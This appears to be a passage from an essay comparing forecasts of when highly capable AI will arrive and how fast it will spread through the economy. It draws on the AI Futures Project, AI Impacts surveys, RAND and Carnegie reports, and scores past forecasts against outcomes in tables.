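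The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, updated its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They used several methods:

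| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up for each point gained on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
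| Full model, keeping only runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

No row includes the share of firms or workers using AI. Adoption still has some influence, since customers' payments help buy the chips. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that by August the group had begun using AI companies' revenue to predict when AI would automate coding. But the group treats revenue as a sign of how capable the models are, like a test score.

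The five methods are less independent than they appear. The biggest influence on the update was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, that figure would be at most about 1.5, and the dates would move later.

These dates also move quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his version of the group's model, which was their most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. A forecast based on the latest measurements responds to a real acceleration within weeks, but it responds just as strongly to a measurement that turns out to be wrong. A forecast based on how electricity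 spread would barely have moved, even if the acceleration were real.

The economists and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because they forecast different things. Suppose AI able to do all office and professional work arrives in 2027. Those jobs make up about 62% of American employment, so with the extreme scenario's gain per task, the formula gives productivity 6% higher at 20% adoption and 18% higher at 60%. Knowing the exact arrival date would still leave a threefold range in the productivity gain. The range would narrow if such AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption, as Aschenbrenner and Davidson expect.

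### Do AI researchers expect a long lag?

Surveys of AI researchers seem to directly measure the lag that experts expect between capability and deployment. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of fully automating labour by 2116. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the 2023 respondents expected diffusion to take about 69 years, longer than factory owners took to adopt electric motors.

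The survey's 69-year gap between the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations is not good evidence that researchers expect slow diffusion. AI Impacts told respondents to the first question to "think feasibility, not adoption". Its later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats both questions as about feasibility and pools the answers, giving a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and 80% by 2103. An occupation is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation, and the two dates should nearly match. The gap therefore mostly measures how much the wording changes the answer. Elsewhere in their report, Sarma and colleagues themselves list it among the effects of wording.

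A newer survey gives a reason to distrust the capability dates too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the famous Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Their median was about 28 years too late on a question in their own field.

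### Diffusion as its own disagreement

Sarma and colleagues are more convincing on why experts disagree, which they trace to three questions. The first is whether bigger versions of today's systems can reach artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The second is how quickly such AI would change the economy, and the third is how quickly AI would improve after matching people. Because these questions are separate, a forecaster can expect human-level AI within a few years but a transformed economy only in the 2040s or later. RAND calls people who hold roughly this view "economic skeptics".

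On the second question, Sarma and colleagues compare the views of Aschenbrenner and Davidson with those of Narayanan and Kapoor. They add commercial and military competition as a reason to expect AI to spread quickly, and a shortage of robots and public opposition as reasons to expect delay. They suspect that the evidence will not settle the question gradually. ChatGPT's quick uptake suggests low barriers to adoption, but the lack of a visible effect on national output is consistent with both slow diffusion and the early part of a productivity J-curve. Sarma and colleagues may be too pessimistic about what evidence can show for present tools, since the share of work hours assisted by AI can be used to test the slow view every quarter. They are probably right about human-level AI, because no past technology could help install itself.

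*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds a similar split among people who forecast AI's effect on jobs. The "alarmed" expect employers to adopt AI fairly smoothly once it can do the work, and white-collar jobs to disappear within about a decade. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades, based on the history of motors and the internet. They also doubt that AI will soon handle long, complicated tasks reliably, so their date rests on two separate judgements. A person could accept the historical comparison and still reject the date, or the reverse.

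### Scoring the forecasts

Few adoption forecasts for AI are old enough to check. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, compared his own and other people's predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. The OpenAI row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
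|---|---|---|
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
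| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, did worse than the AI experts overall. Forecasters underestimated both adoption and capability, but by very different amounts. The gap between 4% and 5.7% of tasks is a little over a year of progress at the pace of growth since late 2024. Todd didn't expect a FrontierMath score of 97% until 2030, so he was off by more than three years. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, an exception to the general underestimate.

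*AI 2027* erred in a different direction. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it in February 2026, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet revenue was ahead of the scenario, which suggests that forecasters with short timelines do not always underrate the obstacles to adoption. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they had published their predictions in advance.

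Longer-range forecasts can't be checked yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the general public expects 10%. The experts' figure looks reasonable, because continuing the growth since late 2024 along an S-curve would give about 21% by the end of 2030. The same experts' median forecast for driverless cars was 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The share would have to double about once a year for six years. Waymo's rides most recently took 19 months to double, so the forecast is probably too high unless Waymo's rivals grow very quickly.
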